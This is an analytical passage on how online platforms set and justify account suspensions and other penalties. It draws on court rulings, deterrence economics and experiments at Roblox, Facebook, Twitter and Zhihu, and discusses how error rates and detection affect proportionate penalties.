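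OLG Bamberg's *Freischaltung von Social-Media-Kanälen im Eilverfahren* (2025) concerned how far a platform may extend a penalty to a user's other channels. In November 2024 a video platform closed several channels belonging to an influencer, citing its rules on spam, deception and fraud, and told him he could no longer have any others. He kept using channels he already had. In January 2025 the platform closed three of these, again without a warning, and argued that he was evading the earlier bans. It also accused him of disguising large-scale copyright infringement. He said the three channels earned him €90,000 a month.

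Another higher regional court, in Bamberg, ordered the platform to reopen the three channels until the end of January 2027. It held that merely continuing to use an existing channel was not an evasion that justified closing all of them. To show necessity, the platform needed a separate reason for each extension of the penalty, and shared ownership of the channels was not enough.

Sometimes the milder measure does not work. According to MTR Legal's *Facebook must fully remove offensive user profiles instead of just posts*, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt decided in June 2025 that Facebook had to take down entire offensive profiles. If someone creates a profile purely to insult another person, deleting only its posts is less intrusive but leaves the source of the abuse in place. The law firm stresses that such decisions depend heavily on the facts of each case.

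Judges also disagree about how much a user loses when an account closes, which affects whether the closure is proportionate. *Meta breached contract by closing Facebook account of historian* (Blocman, 2024) describes a Paris case in which Meta closed the account of a woman who had published an article denouncing the abuses of Islamic State in Africa. Meta sent her a generic email listing several kinds of forbidden content. The judges found that she had plainly condemned the group and awarded her €7,000 for breach of contract, including €2,000 for losing a means of communication. But they found no violation of her freedom of expression, because she could speak elsewhere. By that reasoning, hardly any ban would violate freedom of expression, since almost everyone can speak somewhere else.

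Courts have used several other areas of law against penalties imposed without notice:

- In Berlin, judges held in July 2025 that disabling an Instagram account without first hearing the user can be an abuse of a dominant market position, except in urgent cases, according to LHR's *Instagram account blocked*.
- In Greece, a court temporarily restored a lawyer's accounts after Meta had deactivated them without notice, according to Protothema's *Greek court orders Meta to reactivate user’s Facebook and Instagram accounts* (2025).
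- In Amsterdam, the district court held in Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) that Twitter had breached its contract and the Digital Services Act by "shadowbanning" a user, which means making an account less visible without telling its owner.

A judge can identify a missing warning much more easily than a suspension that is ten days too long, which may be why courts decide so many of these cases on procedural grounds.

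### Comparing platforms with public authorities

Marique and Marique argue that lawyers should call a platform's responses to rule-breaking "sanctions". The word has legal consequences, because public authorities that impose sanctions must usually be able to justify them to an independent reviewer. Like those authorities, platforms write rules, enforce them and settle disputes, and users cannot negotiate the terms. Sanctions can also affect people offline, as when Uber deactivates a driver's account and the driver loses work. A lockout caused by a software fault would not count as a sanction, because the platform did not intend it.

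In their account, how much a platform has to justify depends on whose rule it is enforcing.

| Source of the rule | Example | What the platform must justify |
|---|---|---|
| A clear legal duty | A French court made Yahoo block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia | The response, if the law leaves a choice |
| A law that leaves discretion | Facebook's reviewers applied Germany's Network Enforcement Law | The choice between removal, a lower ranking, a warning and other responses |
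| The platform's own rules | Facebook banned nude pictures | Both the rule and the response |
| A dispute between users | A platform decides which of two users is right | Usually little, because private law settles most of the issues |

If the comment on the holiday photo was legal, the platform would have to defend both its rule against such comments and the seven-day penalty.

Public-law judges have established tests of proportionality, including whether a measure is rationally connected to its aim and whether it is more restrictive than necessary. In 2019 Marique and Marique argued that contract law was often unsuitable for reviewing platforms' penalties, because the terms gave platforms wide discretion and contract claims had no recognised standard of proportionality. They proposed independent reviewers, modelled on administrative law, who could overturn a penalty and award compensation.

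German judges have since made contract law more useful by considering fundamental rights when they decide whether a platform's terms are fair. But the court in the Munich case still did not examine the length of the restrictions. Specialised reviewers have had little time to fill this gap. Meta's Oversight Board published its first decision about a disabled account only in June 2026, in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*.

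### Millions of posts and one user

Platforms cannot spend months on every comment, as a court can on a single account. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that they therefore have to justify their moderation as a system. She calls the older approach, which came from American free-speech law, "posts-as-trumps". It sorted posts into categories and focused on the speaker's interest in each one. She thinks two other principles now matter more. Proportionality means weighing speech against other interests, such as safety and privacy. Probability means accepting that rules applied on this scale will always produce errors, and deciding which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer.

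Her opening example is Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical face masks, which was meant to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Facebook's software hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers and let some scammers' advertisements through. Even if the ban was a good rule in principle, it could still be a bad one to enforce with that software.

The same reasoning applies to suspensions. Suppose software suspends 10,000 people a week for harassment, 500 of them wrongly. Having a person check each case before suspension would reduce the mistakes to 100, but the delay would allow 2,000 more abusive comments. Examining individual comments can't settle whether sparing 400 innocent people is worth allowing those 2,000 comments. Douek wants platforms to be much more open about their reasoning and error rates so that the public can judge such choices.

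Her approach also changes what necessity means. Many of the suspended users might have stopped after a warning. If the software cannot tell which ones, a seven-day suspension could be the least restrictive rule that works, even though it is unnecessary in many individual cases.

One of the 500 innocent users could accept all this and still object that a 5% error rate explains her suspension without justifying it. Marique and Marique point out that judges who apply proportionality normally hear both sides and respond to them, which recognises the dignity of the people involved. Legislators can also change the law if they dislike the result. Marique and Marique found no comparable framework around platforms' decisions. European law now gives her objection some support, since Article 23 requires a case-by-case assessment and the German courts require platforms to let users respond.

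Hearings take time, and a defender of Douek's view could reply that the delay harms victims of harassment. This is a good reason to limit hearings, but not to abolish them. The German rule is a workable compromise. A platform can remove a post at once and hear the user afterwards, because removal is a small burden and the harm may be spreading. It must hear the user before a suspension, which takes away much more. Estimates across millions of posts can help a platform set the usual penalty and decide how much checking to do. But when a user points out that the offensive words were a quotation, the platform knows something about her case that the average error rate doesn't reflect, and it should reconsider its decision.

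## Setting penalties to deter

Suspending one user for harassment may discourage others from harassing people, provided that they hear about the suspension and want to avoid one themselves. Economists and criminologists call this deterrence. A penalty can also deter the user who receives it. According to economists, how large a penalty needs to be to deter people depends on how often the platform catches those who break the rule, which has nothing to do with how much they are to blame.

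### Dividing the harm by the chance of a penalty

The idea appears in Jeremy Bentham's 1789 work, and economists took it up again after Gary Becker's influential 1968 article on crime and punishment. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set out the standard version in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. They had fines and prison sentences in mind, but the same arithmetic works for an online platform.

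Suppose a user is thinking of posting a fake giveaway to collect people's phone numbers. Let *g* be the user's gain from the post, *p* the chance that the platform penalises it, and *s* the size of the penalty. All amounts are in the same unit, which here is the loss a typical user suffers from a one-day suspension. On average the post will cost the user *p* × *s*, so a user who weighs gain against cost will post it only if

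*g* > *p* × *s*

If the platform wants offenders to bear the harm they cause, *h*, it needs *p* × *s* to equal *h*. The penalty should therefore be

*s* = *h* / *p*

Say the giveaway does 10 units of harm. If the platform penalises one such post in five (*p* = 0.2), the penalty should be 10 / 0.2 = 50. If it penalises four in five (*p* = 0.8), a penalty of 12.5 is enough. The average penalty per post is 10 in both cases.

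Better detection is therefore a reason for milder penalties. Meta reports a 10% gain in detection from its language models. If that gain raised *p* by 10% for some kind of violation, the formula would reduce the penalty for that violation by about 9%. If a platform set its suspensions when it relied on users' reports and now catches most violations with software, it should reconsider how long those suspensions should be.

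*p* is the share of all violations of a given kind that lead to a penalty. It is different from the moderator's confidence, which concerns a single post. A moderator might catch only 20% of fake giveaways but be 99% sure about each one it catches. Dividing the harm by confidence instead of *p* would give the harshest penalties to the most doubtful cases.

A moderator who acts within minutes also has to estimate the harm in the formula. Polinsky and Shavell describe a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of a $10 million spill. The state can fine the company $1 million for using the tank, or $10 million if the tank bursts, and either fine deters equally well when enforcement is certain. A platform that removes a false claim about diabetes before anyone has stopped taking insulin can only base the penalty on expected harm, as the state does when it fines the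 company for using the tank.

The formula deters only violations that would gain the user less than the harm they cause. With an average cost of 10, a user who would gain 8 from the giveaway doesn't post it, and one who would gain 12 does. Polinsky and Shavell treat both outcomes as correct, since an act whose gain exceeds its harm leaves society better off. That is reasonable for a driver who speeds to reach a hospital, but much less so for a scammer or someone who enjoys frightening strangers. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some economists refuse to count such gains, which would justify stronger deterrence. For threats and fraud, *h* / *p* is therefore closer to a minimum penalty than a target.

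### What has to be true of users

The calculation works only if users know *p*, respond to it and cannot escape the penalty. All three conditions are doubtful online.

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, asked 3,000 American Twitter users how likely Twitter was to act against a hateful tweet. The median guess was 36%. He had also checked what happened within a month to the hateful tweets in a random sample. Twitter had removed the tweet or suspended its author in 3.6% of cases when he counted tweets that most annotators called hateful, and in 9.1% when he counted only those that all annotators called hateful. For a harm of 10, the formula gives a penalty of 28 using the median guess, and 278 or 110 using the measured rates.

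Users' decisions depend on how likely they think they are to be caught, so Polinsky and Shavell use the perceived probability. They note that an authority may keep the real probability quiet in the hope that people overestimate it, and publishing accurate figures might well have weakened deterrence on Twitter in 2021. A platform that has greatly improved its detection gains little deterrence until users notice. Frequent offenders may know the odds better than the average survey respondent because they have seen how many of their own posts stayed up.

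Some users don't weigh penalties at all. A person who writes a cruel comment in a rage may not think about suspensions until the notice arrives, and the believer in herbal tea thinks he is saving lives. For people whom penalties hardly deter, a heavy penalty has to be justified by incapacitation, which means preventing violations by removing the ability to commit them. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, point out that the best penalty for incapacitation does not depend on *p*. If a suspension is worth imposing because it keeps a spammer off the platform for a month, it is worth the same whether the platform catches most spammers or very few.

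An offender's ability to escape a penalty limits how heavy it can be. In the economic model, a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. The equivalent limit on a platform is often the money and effort needed to open another account. If a spammer can replace an account for 2 units of money and effort, a suspension meant to impose a loss of 50 units imposes a loss of only 2. Suppose the spammer gains 1.5 units from each account and the chance of a penalty is 0.2. The expected penalty is then 0.4 units, and a longer suspension will not increase it. Raising the chance to 0.8 would deter the spammer, because the expected penalty would rise to 1.6 units.

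Suspensions pose a further difficulty even when users cannot escape them. A fine transfers money, but a suspension takes something from the user without giving it to anyone else. It is more like imprisonment, for which Polinsky and Shavell say there is "no simple formula". A longer term deters more people but does more harm to each person it fails to deter, and either effect may be larger. For platforms, *h* / *p* is most exact when the penalty is money, such as withheld advertising earnings. For suspensions, it indicates whether to lengthen or shorten them when detection improves.

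Length is also a poor measure of how much a suspension hurts. Suppose the first day does the user 1 unit of harm but each later day does less, so that 30 days do only 10 units. A one-in-ten chance of a 30-day suspension then deters as well as a certain one-day suspension, but it suspends each offender for an average of three days instead of one. Polinsky and Shavell think prison may work like this, because much of the stigma comes early and people discount the distant future. If suspensions do too, that is a strong argument for short penalties that users can expect.

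### The case for rare, heavy penalties

Becker drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. A one-in-20 chance of a penalty of 200 costs an offender 10 on average, just like a four-in-five chance of a penalty of 12.5. Because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, the state can save money without weakening deterrence by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. Polinsky and Shavell show that in the simplest version of the model, this reasoning leads to setting the fine at the most an offender can pay. The equivalent on a platform would be to check few posts and close the account of anyone caught breaking a rule.

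The argument depends on how much money a lower detection rate saves. Police officers and tax auditors need more hours to catch more people, but once a platform has built a classifier, checking another million posts is fairly cheap. A moderator can also remove a threat before its target reads it, whereas an auditor usually discovers evasion after it has happened. If the platform lets detection fall from 80% to 5%, another 75 threats in every 100 stay up, however many accounts it closes.

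Polinsky and Shavell give another reason to avoid extreme fines for minor offences, which applies even when detection is expensive. A police officer at the roadside notices littering, speeding and drivers who run red lights, so the same effort catches minor and serious offences. Polinsky and Shavell call this general enforcement. The state needs a fairly high *p* to deter the serious offences, because the fines for those are already as high as they can be. The same *p* applies to the minor offences, so their fines don't have to be extreme. Software that scans every post for insults, threats and fraud also detects minor and serious offences together. With *p* at 0.8, the penalty should be 2.5 for a harm of 2 and 50 for a harm of 40.

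Heavier penalties can also reduce *p*, because they give users more reason to hide what they are doing. When Jiménez-Durán collected tweets containing slurs, he also had to search for deliberate misspellings. A heavier penalty also does more damage when it falls on someone who broke no rule.

Polinsky and Shavell treat fairness as something people care about, not as a separate moral test. If users think it unfair to lose an account over one insult, a platform has to keep that penalty low and may need better detection to compensate. If they think it unfair to punish one offender in 20 more harshly because the rest escape, the platform has another reason to catch more people and penalise each one less. A more basic objection is that the formula violates von Hirsch's requirement of parity, since it would give two equally serious violations penalties of 50 and 12.5 only because the software recognises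 one more easily. A platform that accepts his view can still use the formula, but only to decide how much it could shorten its penalties as detection improves.

### Leaving a reason to stop

A platform that closed accounts for every violation would also weaken its deterrence of graver ones. Someone who has posted an insult and expects to lose the account for it faces no further penalty from the platform for publishing the target's address. Marginal deterrence is the incentive to commit a lesser violation instead of a graver one, and it exists only if the graver one carries a heavier penalty. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper, who should always have a reason not to kill the victim.

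Deterrence again depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A platform might suspend users for seven days for a threat and 30 days for publishing someone's home address. If its software catches 90% of threats, which use obvious words, but only 20% of published addresses, the average suspension is 6.3 days per threat and 6 days per published address. The graver violation then has a slightly lower expected penalty, even though the platform ranked the two suspensions correctly. The platform could correct this by lengthening the suspension for publishing an address or by getting better at finding such posts. Better detection avoids placing an even heavier burden on the few people who are caught.

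Marginal deterrence can justify a penalty below *h* / *p* for the lesser of two violations. Suppose a spiteful user can either insult someone, which does 10 units of harm, or publish that person's address, which does 100. The platform penalises half the violations of each kind, and the heaviest penalty it can impose is 100 units.

| | Penalty for the insult | Average cost of the insult | Average cost of publishing the address |
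|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty set at *h* / *p* | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Penalty reduced | 16 | 8 | 50 |

If this user would gain 15 from the insult and 56 from publishing the address, the first set of penalties leaves a net gain of 5 from the insult and 6 from the address, so the user publishes the address. Reducing the penalty for insults raises the net gain from the insult to 7, so the user chooses the insult instead, and the harm falls from 100 to 10. But the lower penalty also attracts people who would gain 9 from an insult, whom the old penalty deterred. Polinsky and Shavell show that, in their model, a small reduction of this kind is worthwhile. How far a platform should reduce the penalty depends on how many of its users are choosing between two violations and how many are choosing between a violation and none.

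Bluesky punishes every violation at its top level with a permanent ban, so its penalties give a spammer who already expects a ban no further reason to avoid threatening the people who complain.

A user who has already posted something harmful also needs a reason to take it down. Polinsky and Shavell discuss a similar incentive for offenders to report themselves. If a violation carries a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $100. An offender who can confess and pay $99 will do so, and deterrence hardly weakens. In the giveaway example with *p* at 0.2, a platform could offer a penalty just under 10, instead of the usual 50, to users who delete the post before a moderator finds it. This reduction would help mainly with violations that software finds slowly or not at all.

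### Longer suspensions on Roblox

The best evidence on the length of suspensions comes from two experiments run in July and August 2024 by Roblox, a platform where people play games built by other users. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports the results. All three researchers worked for Roblox at the time of the study. The first experiment covered 511,304 users who had committed their first violation in a month, and randomly suspended each for either an hour or a day. The second covered 262,745 users with a second violation in a month, who were suspended for either one day or three.

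Everyone in the study was at least 13, and Roblox left out extremely serious violations. Every case began with a report from another user, which classifiers and human moderators then reviewed. The researchers followed each person across all the accounts Roblox could link to them, and counted a violation of any rule as reoffending.

| | One hour or one day | One day or three days |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended during the 26-day experiment | 27.0% or 25.2% (down 6.7%) | 47.2% or 43.4% (down 8.1%) |
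| Share who had reoffended after 21 days | 38.6% or 37.4% (down 3.1%) | 63.0% or 60.1% (down 4.6%) |
| Further penalties per user | 0.67 or 0.63 (down 6.4%) | 1.62 or 1.57 (down 3.4%) |
| Days active on Roblox | No clear change | Down 1.7% |

The 21-day shares are higher because they cover only people whom Roblox suspended early enough to follow for three weeks. The figures for the whole experiment include people suspended near its end, who had little time to reoffend.

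Longer suspensions reduced reoffending, but a penalty 24 times as long lowered the rate by only 1.8 percentage points, or 18 people in every 1,000. Those 1,000 people were suspended for an extra 23,000 hours in total, or about 53 days for each additional person who did not reoffend. The ratio was almost the same in the second experiment, with 2,000 extra days of suspension for 38 fewer people reoffending.

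Some of this reduction was due to incapacitation rather than deterrence. The researchers began counting when the suspension began, so a user suspended for a day had 23 fewer hours in which to misbehave than a user suspended for an hour. A rough calculation suggests that this effect could be large. In the one-hour group, the share who had reoffended rose from 30.8% after 14 days to 38.6% after 21 days, or about 1.1 percentage points a day. Delaying everyone by 23 hours would therefore lower the three-week figure by about one point, and the actual difference was 1.2. In the second experiment, a two-day delay would lower it by about 2.6 points, and the actual difference was 2.9.

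That calculation assumes suspensions kept people off Roblox, but many did not. After the shorter suspension had expired and while the longer one was still running, the longer one reduced reoffending by only 33% in the first experiment and 26% in the second. A suspension that nobody could evade would have reduced it by 100%. Gleason and colleagues think users probably switched to other accounts. Incapacitation was therefore weaker than the calculation assumes, so deterrence may have contributed, but the published results do not separate the two effects.

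The one-hour suspension may also have been milder than it sounds. Roblox counted the time from when a moderator imposed the penalty, even if the user was offline, so some users in that group probably came back after the hour had passed and only had to acknowledge a notice. For them, the experiment compared a one-day suspension with something close to a warning.

Gleason and colleagues conclude that longer suspensions work best on first-time violators, but in absolute terms the longer suspensions prevented no more reoffending in that group than among frequent violators. In the first experiment, suspending people for a day instead of an hour cut reoffending by 12.6% among those with no earlier violations on Roblox and by 4.4% among those with five or more. The rate fell from 12.8% to 11.2% for first-time violators and from 41.5% to 39.7% for frequent ones, so the longer suspension stopped 16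 people per 1,000 from reoffending in the first group and 18 in the second. It also reduced the time that first-time violators spent on Roblox by 5.1%, and had no clear effect on how long frequent violators spent there.

The researchers suggest that a platform could choose the suspension that reduces reoffending most without lowering engagement by more than a set amount. This limit protects the company's revenue, but not the user who loses three days for little benefit to anyone else. A proportionate system would also need to limit the burden on users, for example by setting a maximum number of extra days of suspension for each violation prevented.

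These experiments test only part of the theory. The formula covers everyone who might break a rule, including people who have never been penalized, but the experiments compare only people whom Roblox suspended. Because suspension lengths were random, other users had no new standard penalty to learn about. Gleason and colleagues did check whether a one-day suspension deterred people less when more of their friends had received only an hour, and found no strong evidence that it did.

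### Telling people that they broke a rule

Earlier research on Facebook suggests that even a notice can change behaviour a good deal. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million comments that American adults posted in the summer of 2022. It studied the classifier that enforces Facebook's rules on violence and incitement, which would score a comment such as "You're dead on Saturday". Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. Above a higher one, it deleted the comment and warned the person who posted it.

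Facebook is much more likely to delete a comment that scores just above the deletion threshold than one that scores just below it, although the two are nearly identical. The researchers compared how users who posted the two kinds of comment behaved afterwards. They then divided the difference in behavior by the jump in the chance of deletion, because Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold for other reasons and left up some above it. This method, called a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, imitates a randomized experiment without requiring Facebook to choose at random which threats to leave online.

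Among people with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12 per person, about half the average of 0.23 among people just below the threshold. Deletion also reduced total commenting by roughly a third, which explains some of the drop in violations. The drop in commenting was no longer statistically significant by the third week, but the drop in violations persisted for all four weeks that the researchers examined.

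Facebook also suspended people with one recent violation from posting for 24 hours. Violations fell by 0.11 per person in the following week, about as much as among people who had only been warned. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left the suspension period out of their count, so the fall cannot be explained by people being unable to post, as it might be on Roblox. The two groups differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the suspension had any added effect.

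In the Facebook study, hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author's later behaviour, most likely because the author didn't know about it. Hojati and Nault's *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* distinguishes shadowbanning from removal by whether the user knows. A hidden penalty may protect readers, but it cannot deter someone who doesn't know about it. However, the Facebook study measured hiding only near one threshold, compared deletion with hiding instead of with no action, and cannot separate the effect of losing the comment from that of the warning.

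Deletion also reduced violations by other people in discussions with 20 comments or fewer. This was probably not deterrence, because Facebook gave other readers no sign that it had deleted anything, and they may have broken fewer rules because they had one less provocation to answer.

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, tested a warning without any penalty. They looked for Twitter users who had posted hateful language and followed an account that Twitter had just suspended. Some of these users, chosen at random, received a tweet warning that they could be suspended too. The sender had no power over them and no more than 100 followers, yet a single warning reduced the share of their tweets that were hateful by up to 10%. The effect lasted a week.

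Some of the warnings stressed how much the user would lose if suspended, while others were worded to sound credible or legitimate. The researchers found no strong evidence that stressing the loss made a difference. They also report that users often don't realise Twitter has suspended someone until they hear about it. Suspending one person will not deter that person's followers if they never find out.

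Jiménez-Durán tried to change the chance of a penalty directly. He collected about 6,000 tweets by different users, nearly all containing a slur about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Over the next three weeks, the users whose tweets he had reported posted about as much as the others and were about as hateful. He concluded that content moderation does not seem to moderate users' behavior.

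The experiment is good evidence that reporting a hateful tweet rarely changes its author's behavior, but it provides little evidence about how penalties affect the authors who receive them. Reporting raised the share of tweets that Twitter removed only from 2.1% to 3.5%. Even if each additional removal had stopped an average author from ever posting hate again, hateful posting across the whole group would have fallen by only about 1.4%, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. Twitter also seems to have imposed some penalties that the researcher could not observe, such as temporarily locking accounts, so more people were affected than the removal figures show.

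According to ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), people attacked in tweets spent 13 more minutes a week on Twitter if the tweets had been reported. Enforcement can therefore be worthwhile for the targets of abuse even when it doesn't change the abuser's behavior.

### When a suspension provokes

People sometimes respond to a restriction by trying to reassert their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Moderation and Content Generation*, looked for reactance after temporary bans on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer platform where anyone can see that a user is banned. They found that users posted more answers after a first ban ended, but that the quality of those answers declined. Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026) describes these answers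 as shorter, more negative, less logical and less relevant to the questions.

Users who had earned badges or whose answers Zhihu had highlighted reacted differently to a ban. They posted less afterward, and their posts were better. The researchers suggest that people who feel accepted by a community are more likely to take a penalty as a correction than as an attack. By the third ban, the effects on users in general were much weaker.

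The size of the increase in posting is unclear. The business school reports about 12.7 more answers per person over six weeks, while *Social Media Moderations, User Ban, and Content Generation*, an earlier version of the study, reports an increase of about 13%. The average user in the earlier version's data posted 0.63 answers a week, or fewer than four in six weeks, so a 13% increase would be about half an answer over that period.

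Zhihu did not choose at random whom to ban, either. The researchers compared banned users with people who had never had a ban, and adjusted for lasting differences between them. But a user is more likely both to break a rule and to keep posting afterwards during a burst of posting, so the ban may not have caused all of the increase. Bad answers also usually break no rule, so the results are compatible with those from Roblox. A suspension could make people post more and worse while slightly reducing their violations, and a platform that counts only violations would detect just the reduction.

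### Certainty against severity

Criminologists commonly hold that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. Gleason and colleagues cite reviews which found that harsher punishment does not appear to deter crime, and that the effect of longer prison terms on reoffending varies too much to support a general conclusion. These findings seem to conflict with the results at Roblox, where longer suspensions reduced reoffending.

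Part of the explanation may be that Roblox tested very short penalties. Users may barely notice an hour's suspension, so extending it to a day can make a difference that adding a sixth year to an already long prison sentence does not. Gleason and colleagues mention a 1972 study of children in which one-minute timeouts were followed by 12% more misbehaviour, while timeouts of 15 and 30 minutes both reduced it by about 35%. If suspensions follow the same pattern, going from seven days to 30 would deter very little more. Roblox tested nothing longer than three days, so its experiments cannot justify a month's suspension. Evidence from outside platforms is mixed, since a study of traffic offences found that drivers who lost their licences for 91 to 180 days offended less than those who lost them for up to 30.

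Roblox's experiments included hundreds of thousands of people, enough to detect a 1.5% change in the rate of reoffending. Most studies of prison sentences are far smaller and could easily miss a real effect of 6.7%. Researchers who study prisons also usually start counting when a prisoner is released, so their results exclude the effect of incapacitation, which the Roblox figures include. Prison can also make reoffending more likely by cutting people off from their jobs and law-abiding friends, which a one-day ban from a game does not do.

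The claim about certainty is harder to check on platforms. Roblox changed the length of penalties, not the chance of receiving one. Jiménez-Durán's reports changed the chance of removal by 1.4 percentage points, and nobody told the people who wrote the posts. The findings on notices and warnings fit the idea that users respond to being caught, but they do not measure the effect of catching many more people when users know about it. The case for better detection and milder penalties currently rests more on the advantages of removing harmful posts early and the small returns from longer suspensions than on proof that certainty deters.

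In a survey, Jiménez-Durán told some users that Twitter acted against 3.6% of hateful tweets and others that it acted against 9.1%, which changed their beliefs about enforcement. He was studying the value of moderation to users, so he then measured how much money they would want for giving up social media for a week. A platform could test deterrence by giving randomly chosen users similar information about its own enforcement and counting how many of them went on to break the rules.

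## Penalties when the moderator may be wrong

Moderators penalise innocent users as well as people who break the rules, and the deterrence calculations so far do not include these errors. Because most posts break no rule, even a low error rate can produce many wrongful penalties.

### Why many flagged posts are innocent

Suppose users write 10,000 comments, of which 100 are threats. An automated moderator catches 90 of the threats and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the other 9,900 comments. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are threats, is 90/189, or 48%, even though it classifies 90% of the threats and 99% of the other comments correctly.

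Precision is this low because threats are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 comments were threats, the same moderator would flag 900 threats and 90 innocent comments, for a precision of 91%. In a test sample where half the comments were threats, its precision would be 99%. A platform that tests its software on such a sample will badly overestimate the share of its penalties that are correct.

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Users posted hundreds of billions of items, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. The precision of its removals was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake.

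The 0.1% figure does not show how reliable the removals are. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 9 of every 10,000 posts. Its precision is 90% if it removes 90 of every 10,000 in total, but 50% if it removes only 18. A platform can also reduce its wrongful removals just by removing fewer posts, as Social Media Today pointed out about Meta's results.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, puts Meta's totals for that quarter at more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day. Meta warns that a small drop in precision can mean a great many mistakes. If those 36.5 million were about a tenth of Facebook's removals, each percentage point of precision represented about 3.6 million posts. Instagram's precision had risen to around 92% by the end of June 2026.

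Meta's 0.1% figure is still useful as an estimate of the risk that an innocent post is wrongly removed, since nearly all posts are innocent. If that risk were 0.03% per post and errors were independent, someone who posts 500 times a year would have a 14% chance of at least one wrongful removal that year. In practice, the risk is higher for people whose innocent posts resemble violations.

Both measures can also hide a sudden failure. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period". If Meta had been making 9 mistakes for every 91 correct removals, doubling the mistakes would have cut precision from 91% to about 83% while the bug lasted. But wrongful removals could have doubled from 0.03% to 0.06% of all content and still been under 0.1%. If the bug lasted two days, it would have added only about 2% to the quarter's mistakes.

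All of these figures concern content. They don't show how often Meta wrongly suspends an account, which usually costs the user much more.

### How wrongful penalties weaken deterrence

Comparing a user's gain, *g*, with the expected penalty, *p* × *s*, assumes that obeying the rules costs nothing. If the platform also penalises innocent conduct with chance *q*, a user who obeys expects to lose *q* × *s*. Obeying the rules is then worth only

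(*p* − *q*) × *s*

and a user who weighs gain against cost will break the rule if *g* is larger than that. The economist Ivan Png set out this result in 1986.

If a platform penalises one in five fake giveaways, each doing 10 units of harm, and never penalises anyone wrongly, *h* / *p* gives a penalty of 50. The table shows the penalty that keeps (*p* − *q*) × *s* at 10 when the platform sometimes mistakes a shop's real giveaway for a fake one.

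| Chance of penalising an honest giveaway (*q*) | Penalty needed | Average loss per fake giveaway | Average loss per honest giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 40 | 30 |

Raising the penalty restores the incentive to be honest, but it also makes honest shops lose more. In the last row of the table, an honest shop loses an average of 30 units per giveaway, three times the harm a fake giveaway does. A shop that gains 8 units from each giveaway would stop holding them long before the penalty got that high. When *q* equals *p*, no penalty makes honesty worthwhile.

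The formula compares a violation with a similar lawful act, but a scammer may have no interest in running an honest giveaway. If his alternative is to post nothing, he risks no wrongful penalty by obeying, and the scam still exposes him to the full *p* × *s*. Wrongful penalties then mainly harm honest shops. The formula fits better when someone chooses between two similar posts, such as harsh criticism and an insult. A user who expects a suspension for either has little reason to leave out the insult.

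How a wrongful penalty affects deterrence also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a hacker takes over a shop's account and posts a scam, and the platform suspends the shop. The shop ran that risk whether or not it obeyed the rules, so the risk gives it no reason to start cheating. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) report in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that the economist Henrik Lando used mistakes about identity to argue that convicting innocent people need not weaken deterrence. They also report Isaac Ehrlich's suggestion that a wrongful conviction may even strengthen deterrence if other people believe the person was guilty. A platform could get the same benefit from suspending an innocent user, but only by misleading everyone else.

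Lowering the threshold for a penalty usually raises both *p* and *q*. If *p* rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while *q* rises from 0.02 to 0.15, the difference between them falls from 0.58 to 0.55, so the platform deters fewer offenders even though it catches more of them.

In Png's model, a one-point rise in *q* weakens deterrence as much as a one-point fall in *p*. But among the 10,000 comments above, the fall in *p* means one fewer threat is penalized, while the rise in *q* means 99 more innocent comments are. A platform that considered only deterrence would treat the two changes as equally bad, which is a good reason to also consider the harm to innocent commenters.

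### Wrongful fines in the laboratory

Researchers can learn little from crime statistics about how wrongful convictions affect behaviour, because convictions can rise through more crime, more mistakes or fewer acquittals of guilty people. Rizzolli and Stanca avoided this problem by setting the error rates themselves in two experiments with 192 students in Milan.

In the basic version, each student had €10 and decided whether to steal another €10 from an anonymous partner. Students who stole paid a €10 fine with probability *p*, but kept the stolen money. Students who did not steal paid the same fine with probability *q*. Everyone knew both probabilities before deciding. Each of the 48 students in the first experiment faced every combination of error rates, while each of the 144 in the second faced only one.

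| | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*) × *s* | Stole, first experiment | Stole, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0 | €10 | 29.2% | Not tested |
| Half of thieves escape | 0.5 | 0 | €5 | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| Half of honest students pay | 1 | 0.5 | €5 | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| A quarter of each | 0.75 | 0.25 | €5 | 77.1% | Not tested |

Without errors, a student who stole gained €10 and lost €10, and 29% still stole. With each combination of errors, stealing paid €5 more than honesty on average, and at least three-quarters of students stole. Both kinds of error badly weakened deterrence, as the formula predicts.

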